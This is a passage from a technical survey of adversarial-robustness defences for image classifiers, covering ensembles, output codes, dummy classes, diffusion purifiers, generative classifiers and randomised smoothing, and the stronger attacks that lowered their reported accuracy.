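The attacks had used ten steps of one tenth of the budget each. Ten such steps can just reach the edge of the budget from the original image if they never change direction, but they may not reach the best point from a random start. Tramèr and colleagues kept the designers' trained networks and improved the search:

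| Attack at a budget of 0.01 | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Original PGD | 48 |
| Steps three times as large | 26 |
| 50 steps | 20 |
| 250 steps | 10 |
| Three attempts per image | 7 |
| Boundary attack added | 5 |
| Boundary attack repeated on the remaining images | 0 |

The boundary attack starts from a heavily altered image that the ensemble already mislabels. It then moves along the border between right and wrong labels towards the original image, so it can succeed where PGD gets stuck. The original paper tested several attacks, but three were closely related to PGD and could get stuck in the same way.

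### Members with different numerical precision

EMPIR, a defence from 2020, is an ensemble of networks that store their numbers with different precision. The CIFAR-10 version takes a majority vote among three networks. One has full precision, one has 4-bit weights and one has 2-bit weights. The last two use 2-bit activations, which can take only four values.

Rounding to a few values has no useful gradient, but the designers had already used a BPDA-style replacement. They reported 13.5% accuracy under 40 steps of PGD at a budget of 0.1. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the three networks' probabilities and ran 100 steps of PGD on the result, which reduced accuracy to 1.5% at a budget of only 0.031.

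Their loss was not consistent, because an attacker needs to change only two of the three votes, while the average also rewards changing the third. The simple attack still removed almost all of the accuracy, though a loss designed for voting might have lowered it further.

### Diversity methods since 2020

*Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) describes several later methods designed to keep members from sharing weaknesses more directly than earlier ones did. GAL (2019) shrinks the set of directions in which adversarial examples can lie. DVERGE (2020) uses a new measure of diversity to reduce the weaknesses that members share. TRS (2021) makes the gradients of the members' losses less similar, so that an attack on one member is less likely to work on another. The more recent iGAT includes a theoretical analysis of ensemble defences.

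An ensemble can also become harder to attack without becoming robust if its members' gradients point in different directions, because the sum of those gradients may be a poor guide for finding adversarial examples. To test ensemble defences, *MORA* (2022) proposes an attack that changes how much weight it gives each member.

The fall in ADP's accuracy under attack from 48% to zero is a reason to distrust robustness figures for its successors that come only from a short run of ordinary PGD. Each extra ensemble member of the same size adds a full network's computation to every prediction. Ensemble Everything Everywhere, which combines layers of one network, lost most of its claimed robustness under adaptive attack.

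### Error-correcting output codes

An ordinary classifier has one output per class and learns to give 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, so the target outputs for any two classes differ in only two places. *Error Correcting Output Codes Improve Probability Estimation and Adversarial Robustness* (Verma and Swami, 2019) replaces these targets with longer codes that differ in many places, like those engineers use to protect messages sent over a noisy line.

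A small code for four classes could look like this:

| Class | Code |
|---|---|
| Cat | 1 1 1 1 1 1 |
| Dog | 0 0 0 1 1 1 |
| Car | 0 1 1 0 0 1 |
| Ship | 1 0 1 0 1 0 |

In the simplest design, six networks learn one bit each. The first learns to output 1 for cats and ships and 0 for dogs and cars. For a picture of a dog, the networks should produce 000111. If an attacker flips the second bit, the result is 010111, which differs from the code for "dog" in one place, "cat" in two, "car" in three and "ship" in five. The nearest code is still the one for "dog", so the label is correct.

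If the attacker also flips the first bit, the result is 110111. This differs from "cat" in one place and from "dog" in two, so the label changes to "cat". Any two codes in the table differ in at least three places, which is enough to correct any one flipped bit but not every pair of flipped bits.

The code's columns should differ from each other, as its rows do, because two networks with identical columns would learn the same task and one perturbation could flip both bits. *Error-Correcting Output Codes with Ensemble Diversity for Robust Learning in Neural Networks* (2019) therefore uses a code designed to keep the columns as different as possible.

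Verma and Swami used Hadamard codes, in which any two codewords differ in exactly half of their bits. With ten classes and 16 bits, they differ in eight, the most that any code of this size can guarantee. An attacker must therefore flip at least four bits to change the predicted class. But they divided the bits among four networks, so fooling one network can flip four bits.

Their networks produce values between −1 and 1 instead of definite bits. If s is the list of outputs and Cₖ is the code for class k, also written with −1 and 1, the probability of class k is

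p(k) = max(s · Cₖ, 0) / Σᵢ max(s · Cᵢ, 0)

A class gets a high probability when the outputs agree with most of its code. Verma and Swami argued that this makes the classifier less confident on inputs that lie between classes, and that an attacker has to change several outputs together to produce a confident mistake.

### The instability that hid the attack

The code defence had a reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 57% at a budget of 0.031 and nearly 40% at a budget of 0.5, where true accuracy cannot exceed 10%. Verma and Swami took the decline in accuracy at large budgets as evidence against gradient masking, but accuracy of nearly 40% at 0.5 was a clear sign of masking.

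Tramèr and colleagues traced the problem to the way the software combined the outputs. It mapped each network's output to a fixed range with a sigmoid function, took a logarithm and applied softmax, and the attack's cross-entropy loss then took another logarithm. When a network is confident, the sigmoid is almost flat, so little of the gradient passes back through it. Repeatedly taking logarithms of numbers close to zero also adds rounding errors.

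The attackers removed the sigmoid and the first logarithm and replaced cross-entropy with a margin loss, which reduced accuracy to below 20%. They then targeted each of the nine wrong classes five times from different random starts and kept any successful image found during the search, which reduced accuracy to below 5%. These were all standard changes to an attack, and they showed that the codes had provided very little of the reported robustness.

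### Fixed centres in feature space

Max-Mahalanobis training, which Pang and several co-authors published in 2020, gives each class a fixed point μᵢ in feature space. The network learns a function g that moves each image's features close to the centre of its class. A new image gets the label of the nearest centre:

f(x) = argminᵢ ‖g(x) − μᵢ‖

The original evaluation used the negated distances as logits and attacked the cross-entropy loss. Tramèr and colleagues found that the highest logit was usually near 0 and the others near −200, a gap large enough to make the cross-entropy gradient vanish.

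Dividing the logits by a constant lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 24% to 18%, which confirmed that scale was part of the problem. Tramèr and colleagues then dropped softmax from the attack and minimised

‖g(x + δ) − μᵢ‖²

for each wrong class i in turn. This pulls the image's features straight towards a wrong centre, and it left less than 0.5% accuracy at a budget of 0.031. The theory behind the choice of centres is elaborate, but an attacker needs only their positions.

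### Dummy classes as a place for attacked images to land

Adversarial training requires a network to give a clean image and its attacked copy the same output, which usually lowers accuracy on clean images. DUCAT, a method from 2024, relaxes this requirement by doubling the number of outputs. For K classes, output y is the real class and output K + y is its dummy. The network is trained to classify clean images of dogs as "dog" and attacked ones as "dummy dog". At prediction time, the defence maps "dummy dog" back to "dog", so both outputs count as correct.

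Standard attacks do not account for the translation. They are designed to make any other output score higher than the real class, and the dummy is usually the easiest to raise because the model was trained to use it for attacked images. The example below compares two perturbations of a dog image. An attack succeeds when the margin is positive, and with translation the wrong class must score higher than both "dog" and "dummy dog".

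| Perturbation | Dog | Dummy dog | Cat | Margin without translation | Margin with translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 5 | 2 | 4 | −3 |
| Second | 2 | 2.5 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 |

An ordinary attack tends to find the first perturbation, which the defence maps back to "dog". Only the second produces the wrong label "cat". AutoAttack overestimated the robustness of these defences, even though it ran for 4,900 steps, because it optimised an inconsistent loss.

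### An attack that avoids the dummy

Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, push down the real class and its dummy together. Their attack maximises

a · CE(z/d, y) + (1 − a) · CE(z/d, K + y)

where z is the list of logits and d is the gap between the two highest. Dividing by d keeps the gradient from vanishing, as in the DLR loss. The weight a depends on which of the two safe outputs is higher:

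a = 1 / (1 + exp(−c(z_y − z_{K+y})))

If "dog" scores 4, "dummy dog" scores 3 and c is 2, then a is 0.88 and the attack concentrates on "dog". As the dummy's score rises, the attack gradually shifts towards it. This gradual shift worked better than attacking only the higher output at each step, and the best value of c for standard adversarial training was close to 2.

Yu and colleagues tested DUCAT with three kinds of adversarial training. MART gives more weight to images that the network already misclassifies, and the consistency method penalises disagreement between attacked copies. The results are for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and the last column adds attacks that target particular wrong classes:

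| Training used with DUCAT | Clean accuracy (%) | AutoAttack (%) | DAWA, 100 steps (%) | DAWA, 1,000 steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 88.81 | 58.61 | 32.01 | 29.52 |
| MART | 80.65 | 50.18 | 40.65 | 39.83 |
| Consistency | 89.51 | 57.18 | 34.04 | 31.32 |

DAWA took only three steps to reduce the first defence's accuracy below AutoAttack's final result. On CIFAR-100, the same defence's accuracy was 25.20% under AutoAttack and 10.55% under the longer version of DAWA.

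The comparison does not include the same networks without dummy classes, but earlier results show roughly how the dummy classes affect accuracy. An adversarially trained ResNet-18 has about 85% clean accuracy and 49% robust accuracy at this budget. DUCAT raises clean accuracy by about four points and lowers robust accuracy by about twenty. A defender who wants higher clean accuracy could probably get a similar trade-off from ordinary adversarial training with a smaller budget, and standard attacks would then measure the remaining robustness more reliably.

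## Generative models that clean or classify the input

Purification processes an image to remove any adversarial perturbation before an ordinary classifier labels it. The most effective purifiers use generative models, which learn what natural images look like well enough to produce new ones. Purification doesn't require the defender to retrain the classifier or guess which norm the attacker will use. A generative model can also replace the classifier, labelling the input with the class under which it is most likely.

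### Attacking through a simple transformation

The simplest purifiers are ordinary image-processing steps. JPEG compression, for example, represents each small block of an image as a sum of wave patterns and rounds the strength of each pattern, which removes most faint detail. Chuan Guo and colleagues recommended it as a defence in 2017, and Richard Shin and Dawn Song defeated it the same year by replacing the rounding with a smooth approximation and attacking the compression and the classifier together.

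Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *Keep It Real*, repeated the test with a ResNet-50 on ImageNet at 8/255. With JPEG compression, accuracy was 70.3% on clean images and fell only to 60.8% when the attacker ignored the compression. An attack that took gradients through a smooth version of JPEG reduced accuracy to 5.2%. The strongest attack, a form of BPDA that took its gradients from a small network trained to imitate JPEG, reduced it to 0.24%.

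These attacks work because the classifier is still vulnerable to changes in the patterns that JPEG keeps. An attacker can find changes that survive compression by computing a gradient through it.

Compressing the image 50 times in a row seemed much safer only when the attack computed its gradient through all 50 rounds. Accuracy was then 67.9%, but it was 7.1% when the attack computed the gradient through only one round. The long computation had made the gradient useless. Even a classifier with no JPEG step correctly labelled 78.9% of the images prepared with a gradient through 25 rounds.

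ME-Net deletes random pixels and fills the gaps on the assumption that natural images have a simple, repetitive structure. PixelDefend uses a generative model to move each pixel towards a more probable value. *NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) lists results for both on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, under BPDA with averaging over the randomness. Accuracy fell from 94% to 15% for ME-Net and from 95% to 9% for PixelDefend. ME-Net was one of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke.

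### Adding noise and removing it

A diffusion model is a generative model that learns to remove random noise from images. Weili Nie and colleagues turned it into a purifier, DiffPure, in 2022. DiffPure works in three steps:

1. Add noise to the incoming image x, up to a chosen level t:

 xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · n

2. Remove the noise gradually, by repeating this step from level t down to zero:

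 xₜ₋₁ = (1/√αₜ) · [ xₜ − (1 − αₜ)/√(1 − ᾱₜ) · n_θ(xₜ, t) ] + σₜz

3. Classify the result with the original network.

Here n and z are random Gaussian noise, and n_θ is the model's estimate of the noise in xₜ. The number αₜ is slightly below 1 and sets how much noise enters at level t, while ᾱₜ is the product of α₁ to αₜ. The last term, σₜz, adds a little fresh noise at each step.

On CIFAR-10, DiffPure goes up to noise level 100 out of 1,000, where ᾱₜ is about 0.9. The formula then multiplies the image by 0.95 and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.32. Diffusion models usually rescale colour values to between −1 and 1, so this standard deviation is about 40 on the 0-to-255 scale, five times the attacker's largest change. The noise should hide the perturbation, and the model should then remove both.

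More noise hides the perturbation better but destroys more of the picture. Nie and colleagues proved that the distributions of attacked and clean images grow more alike as noise is added to both. The proof does not guarantee that denoising returns an image to its own class, and a very noisy image of a horse may become an image of a deer. In *ADBM*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) found that robust accuracy rose steadily with the noise level while clean accuracy fell.

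The number of denoising steps matters less if the purifier uses DDIM, a sampling method that adds no fresh noise while denoising. Cutting the steps from 100 to one with the original sampler lowered clean accuracy from 90.5% to 17.6%. Li and colleagues got 91.8% clean accuracy from a single DDIM step, and robust accuracy stayed at about 41%, so much of DiffPure's computation is unnecessary.

### DiffPure under better attacks

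Nie and colleagues reported 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with a WideResNet-28-10 classifier. Computing an exact gradient through the purification needed too much memory, so they used the adjoint method, which estimates the gradient by solving a second equation along the denoising path.

DiffAttack, by Mintong Kang, Dawn Song and Bo Li, lowered accuracy to 46.88%. It added a surrogate loss that rewards the attacker for disrupting the intermediate images, but its gradients were still approximate. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (Du, Hill and Cai, 2026) computed exact gradients and lowered accuracy to 42.75%.

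| Attack on DiffPure | Accuracy as first published (%) | Accuracy averaged over 50 purifications (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Adjoint method | 70.64 | – |
| DiffAttack | 46.88 | 61.57 |
| Exact gradients | – | 42.75 |

The last column comes from Du and colleagues, who tested both attacks on the same 510 images. In their test, the attack using exact gradients lowered accuracy by almost 19 points more than DiffAttack did.

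Li and colleagues had already used exact gradients in 2024, on DiffPure with a larger classifier. DiffPure's reported accuracy was 71.29% against attacks using the adjoint method and 51.13% against attacks using gradients taken through a shorter denoising process. An attack with exact gradients, 200 steps and 20 noise draws per step lowered it to 45.83%. Doubling the number of steps or draws made almost no difference. With about 500 images in each test, chance can move a result by about four points, so the two exact-gradient figures agree within that margin.

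DiffPure with a ResNet-50 had a reported accuracy of 40.93% on ImageNet with perturbations of up to 4/255. Its accuracy under the exact-gradient attack was 22%, measured on only 100 images.

### Gradient checkpointing

To compute a gradient through a chain of steps, software normally stores all the intermediate results of every step, because the chain rule needs them on the way back. A purifier runs a large network dozens or hundreds of times per image, so these results soon fill a graphics processor's memory. Gradient checkpointing stores much less and repeats some of the work:

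1. Run the purification once, saving only the image xₜ and the random noise zₜ at each step.
2. Take the last saved image and noise, and repeat that one step, this time with its intermediate results.
3. Multiply the gradient of this step by the gradient from the steps that follow it:

 ∂L/∂xₜ = ∂L/∂xₜ₋₁ · ∂xₜ₋₁/∂xₜ

4. Discard the intermediate results and go on to the step before.

The attacker has to save the noise because repeating a step with new noise would produce a different image. The images and noise saved for 1,500 steps take little memory, about nine million numbers for a CIFAR-10 image of 3,072 values.

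Du and colleagues found that this kept GPU memory use constant but doubled the computing time. Ordinary software ran out of memory after 150 steps on the same purifier. The attack is still slow, and one full experiment on DiffPure took nine days. But it took 18 minutes per image, compared with 23 for the adjoint method.

### Why one failure is not enough

DiffPure may give the same image different labels on different runs. DiffAttack counted an image as broken if even one purification during the attack led to a wrong label, which exaggerates the attack's success. Suppose the purified image gets the correct label 95% of the time, whatever the attacker does. Over 100 attack steps with one purification each, the chance that the image is never mislabelled is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, so almost every image would count as broken even if the attack had no effect.

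Du and colleagues instead save the altered images and purify each one again with fresh noise. They average the classifier's scores over 50 purifications and count the attack as successful only if the average gives the wrong label. This rule raised the measured accuracy under DiffAttack from 46.88% to 61.57%.

Testing with a single fresh purification per image would give an unbiased estimate of accuracy for a defence that runs once, but the results are noisy. In three trials on the same 60 images, accuracy ranged from 48.3% to 58.3% with one purification and from 55.0% to 58.3% with 50. Averaging also tests a slightly different defence, because it corrects occasional mistakes on images that usually get the right label and makes errors more consistent on images that usually get the wrong one. It raised DiffPure's accuracy on clean images from 89.0% to 93.3% but lowered its accuracy under the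 exact-gradient attack from 45.7% to 42.8%.

Räber and colleagues saw the same effect when they attacked a nine-step diffusion purifier on ImageNet at 8/255, starting with 64 images that it labelled correctly. In the second half of the attack, accuracy averaged 28.1%, but only 14.1% of the images had never been mislabelled. The lower figure matters if an attacker can submit an image repeatedly and needs only one success. A fair comparison would then measure how often unaltered images fail after the same number of tries.

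### Energy-based purifiers

An energy-based model gives each image x a number U(x), its energy, which is low for images that resemble the training data. The probability of an image is proportional to exp(−U(x)). Mitch Hill, one of the designers of the exact-gradient attack, had earlier built a purifier of this kind with two other researchers. It repeatedly moves the image downhill in energy and adds a little noise z:

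xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − (η²/2) ∇U(xₖ) + ηz

where η sets the step size. The purifier takes 1,500 such steps. Its designers reported 54.90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, using BPDA because an exact gradient needed too much memory.

An exact gradient does not help against the original network. The derivative of one step is

∂xₖ₊₁/∂xₖ = I − (η²/2) ∇²U(xₖ)

where I leaves a gradient unchanged and ∇²U contains the second derivatives of the energy. The original network's activation function consists of straight pieces, so its second derivatives are zero almost everywhere. The exact derivative is then just I, which is the approximation that BPDA uses. Du and colleagues therefore trained a version with a smooth activation function and attacked that.

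| Purifier | Clean accuracy (%) | BPDA (%) | Exact gradients (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous diffusion (DiffPure) | 93.33 | 86.08 | 42.75 |
| Discrete diffusion | 92.94 | 76.47 | 35.29 |
| Energy-based, smooth version | 85.69 | 49.80 | 6.08 |

All the figures in the table are averages over 50 purifications, with perturbations of up to 8/255. One of the two diffusion purifiers treats the noise level as continuous, while the other treats it as a series of fixed steps.

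The 6.08% applies only to the smooth version. But the original kept 53.5% under the same kind of BPDA attack, close to the smooth version's 49.8%, so the original's apparent strength more likely comes from its activation function than from real robustness. An attacker could test this by preparing images on the smooth version and submitting them to the original.

BPDA failed against the diffusion purifiers for a different reason: they change an image much more than it assumes.

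### Does purification restore the original image?

*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Liu and Wei, 2025) found that DiffPure moves attacked images further from the clean originals, although the DiffPure paper describes the method as recovering the clean image. On CIFAR-10, the average l2 distance from the originals was 1.08 before purification and 3.64 after it. The purified images also scored lower on a standard measure of visual similarity.

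Most of this movement comes from the purifier's own noise. When Liu and Wei purified one image several times, it moved in a different direction each time, with an average correlation of 0.22. When they kept the random numbers fixed and varied the image slightly, the correlation was 0.93. The purifier's noise caused about 170 times as much variance in the output as the differences between inputs did.

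Liu and Wei then attacked the purifier with the random numbers fixed in advance and known to the attacker. Accuracy was 23.7%, compared with 71.9% under plain PGD and 59.3% under PGD with averaging over random draws. Another group that also gave the attacker the random numbers measured 16.8%. Liu and Wei conclude that most of the reported robustness is gradient masking caused by randomness, and that only the 23.7% is genuine.

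### Is the randomness a real defence?

Whether the remaining gap counts as robustness depends on the threat model. Under Carlini and colleagues' rules, a defender may keep its random numbers secret if it draws new ones for each input. The 23.7% figure therefore applies to an attacker who knows the random numbers, which a real attacker would not. It would be the right figure for a purifier that always used the same random numbers.

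Liu and Wei argue that the best perturbation changes with the noise. Their perturbations for two different noise draws had an average correlation of 0.08, and averaging the gradient over many draws raised the correlation with the ideal perturbation only to 0.17. But a perturbation can fool the classifier on most draws without being the best one for any of them. Using exact gradients, Du and colleagues found such a perturbation for more than half of their images, and these perturbations still worked when results were averaged over 50 fresh draws.

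Their 35.29% for discrete diffusion is also far below the 59.3% that Liu and Wei measured with averaging. The two tests used different images and settings, but some of the apparent protection from randomness probably came from the use of a weaker attack. If the known-noise figures are a fair guide, the unpredictable noise now adds between 10 and 30 points on CIFAR-10. Further searching could reduce that gain, although Li and colleagues gained nothing from doubling the effort.

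### Compression of small differences

With the random numbers fixed, the purifier still provides some protection. Liu and Wei attribute this to compression, meaning that two slightly different images end up closer together after purification. Their compression rate is

‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖ / ‖δ‖

where g is the purifier with its noise fixed and δ is a small random change. At a rate of 0.25, a change of length 1 reaches the classifier with a length of 0.25. The table gives the rate and the accuracy against an attacker who knows the noise:

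| Noise level | Compression rate | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.552 | 0.1 |
| 50 | 0.299 | 8.6 |
| 100 | 0.231 | 23.7 |
| 150 | 0.201 | 35.3 |

Denoising compresses perturbations most in the directions where the data vary least. In the simple case where the data are normally distributed with variance s² in some direction, one small denoising step of size h multiplies a perturbation in that direction by 1 − h/s². With h = 0.05, a direction with variance 1 keeps 95% of the perturbation, while one with variance 0.1 keeps only half. Natural images vary a lot in a few directions and very little in most others. The purifier therefore removes changes that make an image look unnatural and keeps those that turn it into a different natural image.

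Liu and Wei used the compression rate to predict robustness without running an attack. They measured how large a perturbation the classifier could withstand on each purified image, and counted the images for which this exceeded the attack's budget after compression. They predicted 26.0% accuracy for the standard sampler and 10.6% for DDIM, and accuracy under attack was 23.7% and 10.9%. For a version that skipped adding noise, they predicted 40.9% and measured 34.9%. Such predictions can be too high because the rate is an average over random changes, while an attacker looks for the directions that shrink least.

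### Does a realistic output help?

Räber and colleagues emphasise realism, or how closely the purifier's output resembles a natural image. They tested neural networks that compress images, several of which can fill in plausible detail, such as leaf texture, where compression has removed it. These networks use no random numbers when they run, so randomness cannot explain the results.

One such network, CRDR, has an adjustable realism setting. On ImageNet at 8/255, the strongest of several short attacks left 8.6% accuracy at the lowest setting and 21.2% at the highest. Räber and colleagues conclude that realism itself gives protection and that the gain is not due to gradient masking, because the loss surface was about equally rough at both settings.

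Longer attacks removed most of the protection. The table shows accuracy under PGD at 8/255 on 5,000 images:

| PGD steps | Low realism (%) | High realism (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.56 | 24.36 |
| 50 | 3.12 | 10.86 |
| 100 | 2.42 | 8.86 |
| 400 | 1.52 | 6.46 |

The realistic version remains more accurate, but accuracy was still falling between 200 and 400 steps. It also started with higher clean accuracy, 62.0% compared with 46.1%, so it had more correct labels to lose. Realism helps a compression network, perhaps mainly because the output contains fewer artefacts unfamiliar to the classifier, but little robustness remains at this budget. Adding CRDR to eleven networks that were already robust made all of them less accurate under attack.

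Robust accuracy also depends on the purifier's training data. When Du and colleagues replaced the CIFAR-10 diffusion model with one trained on pictures of food, robust accuracy fell to 7.65%. With a model trained on CINIC-10, which combines CIFAR-10 with ImageNet pictures, it was 37.89%. A purifier therefore has to be trained on the kind of image it protects, and a defender should check this before using a ready-made diffusion model.

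### Purifiers trained on attacked images

DiffPure's denoiser has seen only noisy versions of clean images. Li and colleagues fine-tune it on attacked ones. Their method, the adversarial diffusion bridge model (ADBM), trains the denoiser on inputs of the form

xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · n + cₜδ

cₜ = ᾱ_T (1 − ᾱₜ) / [ √ᾱₜ (1 − ᾱ_T) ]

where x is the clean image, δ is an adversarial perturbation and T is the level at which purification starts. At level T, the perturbation has the same strength as in a noised attacked image. At level zero, cₜ is zero and only the clean image is left. The model thus learns a path from the attacked image to the clean one.

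To find δ, ADBM runs three PGD steps through the denoiser and a frozen classifier, keeping the noise level and the random noise the same throughout. This is adversarial training applied to the purifier instead of the classifier. Training ADBM takes about a tenth as many steps as training the original diffusion model.

In the designers' tests on CIFAR-10, with exact gradients and 20 noise draws, ADBM had 47.7% robust accuracy at 8/255, compared with 42.2% for DiffPure. Both figures vary by about two points between runs, so the gain is modest. Some earlier attempts to improve DiffPure had done worse than the original. One that steered the denoiser towards the input image had only 22.1% robust accuracy, probably because the steering also restored the perturbation.

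Purifiers have a clearer advantage when the attacker uses a norm that the defender did not train for:

| Defence | l-infinity, 8/255 (%) | l1, budget 12 (%) | l2, budget 1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best l-infinity adversarial training in the comparison | 70.72 | 8.48 | 28.98 |
| DiffPure | 42.2 | 44.3 | 60.8 |
| ADBM | 47.7 | 49.6 | 63.3 |

The l1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. Li and colleagues attacked the adversarially trained network with AutoAttack and the purifiers with PGD plus averaging, which they found stronger against randomised defences. The purifiers' figures may still be too high, but they lead by a wide margin on the unfamiliar norms.

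### More noise with a correction

The noise-amplified diffusion defence (NADD) of Nguyen and colleagues adds much more noise than DiffPure and prevents the image from drifting away by pulling it towards a target. The target is the incoming image plus a random displacement whose length lies between two limits, so it falls within a ring around the input. If the target were too close, the purifier would rebuild the perturbation, and if it were too far, the image could end up in another class. Each denoising step becomes

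xᵢ = xᵢ₊₁ + (tᵢ − tᵢ₊₁) · [ (1 − wᵢ) Φ + wᵢc ]

Here Φ is the diffusion model's usual direction, c is the direction that leads to the target, and tᵢ is the noise level. The weight wᵢ shrinks as the noise falls, and the correction stops before the end. When Nguyen and colleagues applied the correction until the end, robust accuracy fell almost to zero.

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the paper reports 59.52% accuracy under PGD with exact gradients and 20 draws, and 71.09% under AutoAttack, so AutoAttack was the weaker test here. The headline ImageNet result, 44.23% at 4/255, comes from AutoAttack and may therefore overstate robustness.

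Nguyen and colleagues call NADD's ImageNet figure a record for both purification and adversarial training, but newer robust networks exceed it. Their paper compares NADD with adversarially trained networks that reach at most 39.11%, whereas Räber and colleagues list eleven newer robust networks that keep at least 58% under PGD at the same budget. Most of those eleven are much larger, so NADD may still be strong for its classifier.

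NADD's gain in speed is more certain. It purifies an ImageNet image in 1.08 seconds, compared with 47 seconds for a purifier that runs its diffusion model eight times. Nguyen and colleagues leave attacks designed against the correction to future work. The correction's target depends on the incoming image, so an attacker could look for perturbations that the correction preserves.

Diffusion purifiers also do well when the attacker cannot compute gradients. Li and colleagues tested defences on photographs of house numbers, using three query-based attacks and one transfer attack. Average accuracy was 92.2% for DiffPure, 93.2% for ADBM and 81.4% for the best adversarially trained network. The purifiers' random noise may account for some of this advantage. Other researchers combine a diffusion denoiser with randomised smoothing to obtain a certified radius.

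### Choosing the most likely class

An ordinary classifier learns the probability of each label given the image. A generative classifier learns how likely the image is under each class and applies Bayes' theorem:

p(y|x) ∝ p(x|y) · p(y)

If all classes are equally common, a generative classifier chooses the class y with the highest likelihood p(x|y) for the image x. A small change to the image should change these likelihoods only slightly. An attacker would have to make the image a better example of the wrong class than of the right one to change the label, and a person might then see the wrong class too.

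Lukas Schott and colleagues built such a classifier for handwritten digits in 2018 and called the method analysis by synthesis. Each digit has its own variational autoencoder, a generative model that turns a short code z into an image. To classify an input x, the method searches for the code that reproduces it best and scores each digit y by

max over z of [ log p(x|z, y) − penalty(z) ]

where the penalty is larger for codes that are unusual for that digit. For a slightly altered 4, the model for "4" can usually find a close match with an ordinary code, while the model for "9" has to accept a poor match or an unusual code.

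Schott and colleagues tested their model against gradient-based, gradient-free and transfer attacks, and against one designed specifically for it. They reported robustness to l0, l2 and l-infinity changes on MNIST. Photographs are harder for this approach because most of an image's likelihood depends on background and texture, which are only weakly related to its class.

Yingzhen Li, John Bradshaw and Yash Sharma avoided this problem in a variational classifier for CIFAR-10 by modelling the features of an ordinary network instead of the pixels. This brought back the network's vulnerability. Tramèr and colleagues altered each image until its features matched those of an image from another class. The generative model then received almost the same input as it would for a genuine member of that class, and the attack succeeded 100% of the time.

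### The robust diffusion classifier

Huanran Chen and colleagues returned to pixels in 2023 with the robust diffusion classifier. It uses a diffusion model that takes a class label as an extra input, and scores each class by how well the model predicts added noise:

score(y) = −E ‖n − n_θ(xₜ, t, y)‖²

E averages over noise levels t and random noise n. If the mean error is 0.021 when the model is conditioned on "dog" and 0.024 when it is conditioned on "cat", the classifier outputs "dog". The score approximates a lower bound on log p(x|y), up to a constant. Before scoring, the method also adjusts the image in a few steps to make it more likely under the model.

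The diffusion classifier had a reported robust accuracy of 75.67% on CIFAR-10 for perturbations of up to 8/255, about the same as the best adversarially trained networks. It computes each score by adding up separate noise predictions instead of passing the image through a long chain of steps, which makes exact gradients easier to compute than for DiffPure. It still adjusts the image in a short chain of steps before scoring, so an attack has to include them.

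The amount of computation required is the main obstacle to both using and testing the classifier. With ten classes and 1,000 noise levels, a full score takes 10,000 runs of the diffusion model, while a purifier with DDIM can work with one. Li and colleagues, whose team includes Chen, estimate that the classifier needs thousands of times as much computation as purification, and they left it out of their comparison because they lacked the computing resources to run it. An attack with 200 steps would need at least 200 times as much computation per image as a full score. The 75.67% figure comes from the designers' own tests, and DiffPure's first published figure was nearly as high before better attacks lowered it by 28 points.

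## Defences with a proven guarantee

Accuracy under attack depends on the strength of the attack, and many published figures have fallen once someone found a stronger attack. For each input, a certified defence computes a certified radius, within which it is proven that no perturbation can change the predicted label. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) names randomised smoothing and Lipschitz-constrained networks as the strongest designs for l2 perturbations. Randomised smoothing takes a vote over predictions on many noisy copies of the input, and Lipschitz-constrained networks limit how fast a network's outputs can change as its input changes.

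### What a certificate promises

Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test inputs that a classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r. It is a lower limit on the true robust accuracy, whereas accuracy under attack is an upper limit. If a classifier has 60% certified accuracy and keeps 70% accuracy under the strongest attack tried, its true robust accuracy is between 60% and 70%. Part of the gap may come from the proof, because a method may fail to certify an input even when no permitted perturbation can fool the classifier. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) describes certificates as sound but not complete for this reason.

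A certificate guarantees that a label is stable, but the label may still be wrong. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out that a network that is confidently wrong about an image stays wrong throughout the certified radius. Certified accuracy accounts for this by counting only correct labels, but a defender classifying a new image doesn't know the correct label.

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certificates are misleading as a security measure, because an image that an attacker has already altered can also receive one. This can happen, but the certificate still limits what the attacker can have done. If the attacker's budget is 0.3 and the altered image has a certified radius of 0.5, the original image lies within that radius. The classifier must therefore give both images the same label, though that label may be wrong.

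Certifying an ordinary network exactly is about as hard as finding its smallest adversarial perturbation, and by 2019 exact methods had not worked on networks with more than about 100,000 activations. Faster methods bound the possible values one layer at a time, but the bounds tend to become too loose to prove much about a large network.

### Randomised smoothing step by step

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, avoid this difficulty by proving the robustness of a vote instead of a network. Their method works with any base classifier:

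1. Make 100 copies of the image and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value in each copy.
2. Classify all the copies and take the most common label as the candidate.
3. Classify another 100,000 noisy copies and count how many get the candidate label.
4. From this count, compute a lower bound p on the probability that a noisy copy gets the candidate label. The bound holds with 99.9% confidence.
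5. If p is at most 0.5, abstain. Otherwise, return the label with the certified l2 radius

 R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Its inverse, Φ⁻¹(p), is the point below which a share p of the distribution lies, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28, or 0.64, for colour values from 0 to 1.

An l-infinity attacker can change all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. If each changes by ε, the l2 length of the perturbation is ε√3,072, or about 55ε. An l2 radius of 0.64 therefore guarantees that the label stays the same only up to ε = 0.0115, or about 3/255.

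### Why the radius holds

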